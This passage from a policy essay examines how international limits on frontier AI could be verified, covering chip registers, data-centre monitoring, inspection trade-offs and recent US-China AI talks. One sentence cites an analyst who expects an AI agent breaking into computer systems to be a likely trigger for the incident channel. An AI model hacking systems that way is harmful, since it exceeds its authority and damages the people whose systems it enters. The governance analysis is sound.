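Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the most effective at finding secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a state's own project would be riskier, so he also suggests asylum for the informant's whole family. But the defector who revealed the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme came forward well over a decade after the violation began, which is longer than any plausible breakout time for an AI project.

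Inspections depend on governments being willing to demand them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse, but no state has ever demanded one.

Reviewing large training runs is the most useful idea on the list, because inspectors would not need to find the secret laboratory. A state might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would then want to use the method on a large cluster. If inspectors review everything that large clusters train, the state must either reveal the method or leave it unused. The review fails if the state has also hidden a large data centre.

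### Why research is harder to check than a large training run

A large training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months and uses as much electricity as a town. Research can use far less. Many of the innovations mentioned earlier, which took fewer than eight H100s, needed no more than roughly 10²¹ operations each, a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights. Eight H100s fit in one cabinet and draw about 10 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

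Banned research can also be hard to distinguish from permitted work. Inspectors may be able to tell from a chip's use of power and memory whether it is training a model or running one, but a banned experiment and a permitted one can use the same chips in the same way and differ only in what the researcher hopes to learn.

People are currently the scarcer input. A secret project needs some of the few people who can advance the field, and rivals can notice when several of them stop publishing or change jobs, much as Flerov noticed the missing uranium papers. Watching researchers will help less if AI systems take over the research, because a project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and copies are easy to hide. According to Scher, though, close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

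None of the systems he describes could therefore detect ideas that nobody has yet tested on a computer, or small clusters. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they can be used both for experiments and for running AI systems that do research.

A ban could still reduce research that inspectors cannot see, because most companies and scientists obey the law and investors avoid illegal work. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. This estimate fits companies and academics better than states. Rival governments worry most about secret state projects, whose staff would be acting on orders and would have little to fear from their own police.

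### Counting chips

Because inspectors cannot find every experiment, most proposals start with chips. Chip accounting means keeping a register of advanced chips from the factory onward and comparing it with what inspectors find in data centres. New chips are easier to track because only a handful of companies can make them. Existing chips, especially smuggled ones, are harder to count, so a register would begin with large gaps.

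Failing to account for even a small percentage of chips could matter. Suppose inspectors can account for 99 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, and one state has secretly gathered the missing 200,000 in one place. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. If inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent, the missing 20,000 would take about 21 weeks. Detecting and stopping a violation takes 9 weeks in the earlier example, so inspectors could stop the second run before it finished, but not the first.

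The calculation is pessimistic, because a state would have trouble collecting every missing chip and hiding a building that uses so much power and has cooling equipment that satellites could spot. But no realistic chip register could rule out research, since the 20,000 missing chips would be enough for 2,500 groups of eight.

### Watching data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that the chips stay there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible, with a readiness time of under two years. American and Soviet inspectors similarly watched the gates of each other's missile factories under arms control treaties. Data centres already have fences and cameras, so the main change would be to let foreign inspectors use these or install their own.

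Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. The draft treaty would have inspectors continuously measure each declared site's power use, heat and network traffic. These measurements give clues, but they are difficult to interpret at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI work with other computing. The draft also mentions restricting the numerical precision of chips. AI systems can work with roughly rounded numbers, while many scientific simulations need precise ones, so a chip limited to one level of precision is less useful for the other kind of work.

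There is not yet a reliable way to prove to a distrustful foreign government which program a chip has run. Scher says that such checks need significant research before they can be used. Where inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the draft treaty would require the chips to be switched off, with continued checks that they stay off. Inspectors could verify this with present technology. But the owner would lose all the legitimate work those chips do, so governments would probably accept shutdowns at a few doubtful sites at most.

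### The trade-off between transparency and security

Better instruments would not remove the political obstacles. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an inspection intrusive enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that would help the other side win a war. A state then refuses the inspection even if it does not intend to cheat.

Suppose inspectors' access is rated from 0 to 10. One state needs at least level 6 to be confident that its rival is complying, but the rival believes that anything above level 4 would expose it to attack. No level is acceptable to both, although both would prefer the limit to a race.

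After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government had to let United Nations inspectors search for forbidden weapons, including at sites used by the forces that protected him. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on those forces. Iraq therefore obstructed the inspectors, which looked like proof that it was hiding weapons, even after it had destroyed nearly all of them.

The problem is at least as serious for AI. An inspector who checks a laboratory's code for new methods will see those methods and can take them back to their own country. A data centre may be running intelligence analysis or weapons design alongside ordinary commercial work. Rivals considering sabotage could also use a full list of sites to choose targets.

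One reply is that inspectors can learn a single fact without learning the rest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors used a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. This caused little disruption to the missile forces. Scher's automated code review has the same purpose, since it could report only whether a program breaks the rules. The draft treaty would likewise rely more on automation and send fewer foreign visitors to sensitive sites.

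This is promising for a limit on the size of training runs, because the number of chips and the energy they use are physical quantities, but it is less convincing for research. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on measurements that experts on both sides can check, and that AI has no comparable test for whether a system will be harmful. Automated review also requires both states to trust the reviewing software. The inspected state may fear that the software sends secrets abroad, and the inspecting state may fear that its host has tampered with it. Both would have to examine and approve the same program, and to be sure that it was the one running.

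### Technology that looks civilian

The second obstacle concerns the technology itself. Vaynman and Volpe find that control is difficult when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike or when it is integrated into much of the economy and the armed forces, and hardest when both are true. Inspectors need to see more to detect cheating if the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely integrated, each extra look reveals more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

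Either feature alone may be manageable. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but few states have such plants and little else goes on inside them, so a state can admit inspectors without revealing much about its other activities. A widely used technology is also manageable if its military version is easy to recognise from a distance.

AI has both features. A model that counts lorries in satellite photographs can also count tanks, and the same data centre can serve both a bank and an army. Companies and armed forces are using AI in more of their work each year, so inspections will probably reveal more in future than they would now.

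Katzke and Futerman's answer, described earlier, is to ban only superintelligence projects, which need the largest data centres. More generally, if a treaty bans every training run above a certain size, inspectors do not have to decide whether a run is military or civilian. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants used the same reasoning when they proposed to make any national plant doing dangerous nuclear work a violation in itself. But under such a ban, states also give up the civilian benefits of large models.

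The reply works as long as the dangerous capability requires a large run. It doesn't apply to research, because banning all small AI experiments would stop much of modern science. A treaty on research would have to distinguish experiments by purpose, and Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests that inspectors will find this most difficult.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have so far accepted much less than any of these proposals would require. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. Neither government had to give up much, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

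The broader declarations are also voluntary. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing states agree that their armed forces should test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a further declaration, but the United States and China declined.

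Like the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, these texts concern how armed forces use AI. They do not limit research. They may still influence careful armies as they design and buy their systems, but a rival could not rely on the texts because it could not tell whether an army had followed them.

### The US-China dialogue

The first talks on AI between the US and Chinese governments under President Trump resulted from his summit with Xi in May 2026. The two sides held a first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue.

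The governments announced the arrangement at the end of Xi's state visit that week. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text said "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two versions are otherwise nearly identical. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by the end of November, and set up a communication channel for incidents. InfoCom notes that the governments did not specify which incidents would count, what each side would tell the other, or when the channel would open.

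In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to handle the messages. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

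Such a channel could help meet part of the timing requirement, because officials who saw something suspicious could ask about it at once and decide faster. It would not help them detect a violation the other side was hiding, since each government would choose what to report. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish measures like this, which build confidence through openness, from agreed limits. They suggest that it may be too early for limits on AI, and that confidence-building measures could come first.

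Bessent has described a wider agenda. In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he has also named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects. The spread of these capabilities is the most promising subject for an agreement, because both governments would gain from keeping them away from others, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. Like NPT+, though, such an agreement would leave the two free to race each other.

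### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the second session of the dialogue had taken place by then. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

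The US-China agreement on human control of military AI appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough followed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

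Bessent also described the agreement's scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major" military actions or operations. The first would rule out a ship's defences firing automatically at an incoming missile, which navies have allowed for decades. The second would permit this and much more, depending on what counts as major. Without a written text, each side can interpret the agreement differently.

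| Statement or arrangement | What it covers | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | No agreed method |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Responsible military use of AI | No agreed method |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Exchange of views and warnings | It sets no limit to check |
| US-China understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, or in major ones | No announced method |

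None of these is a verifiable limit, and none restricts research. They still have some value, because a president who has publicly promised human control may face consequences for abandoning it, and officials who meet regularly may be less likely to misread an accident as an attack. But these benefits depend on each government's good faith, and a verifiable limit is useful because it can work without it.

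### Pacing and the refusal to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, asks for tools to pace AI development, a step between these statements and a treaty. Governments could pay for such tools, such as better chip registers or ways to prove what a chip has computed, before they agreed on any limit.

The United States has refused to slow AI development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports, although he added that "we have to be careful". In the same interview about human control, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened its controls on chips and rented computing power. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations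 to have a central role in governing AI, but that position does not commit China to slowing down.

A government that holds these views could still want the verification tools. Better accounting of chips would help the United States enforce its export controls, and a way to check what a data centre is doing would help it apply the new rule on rented computing. China has less reason to welcome tools that would first be used to enforce controls against it, so who builds them may matter as much as whether they work. Even the simplest monitoring of data centres could take up to two years to prepare. If each side waited to start until it wanted a limit, AI would keep advancing while the monitoring was being prepared.
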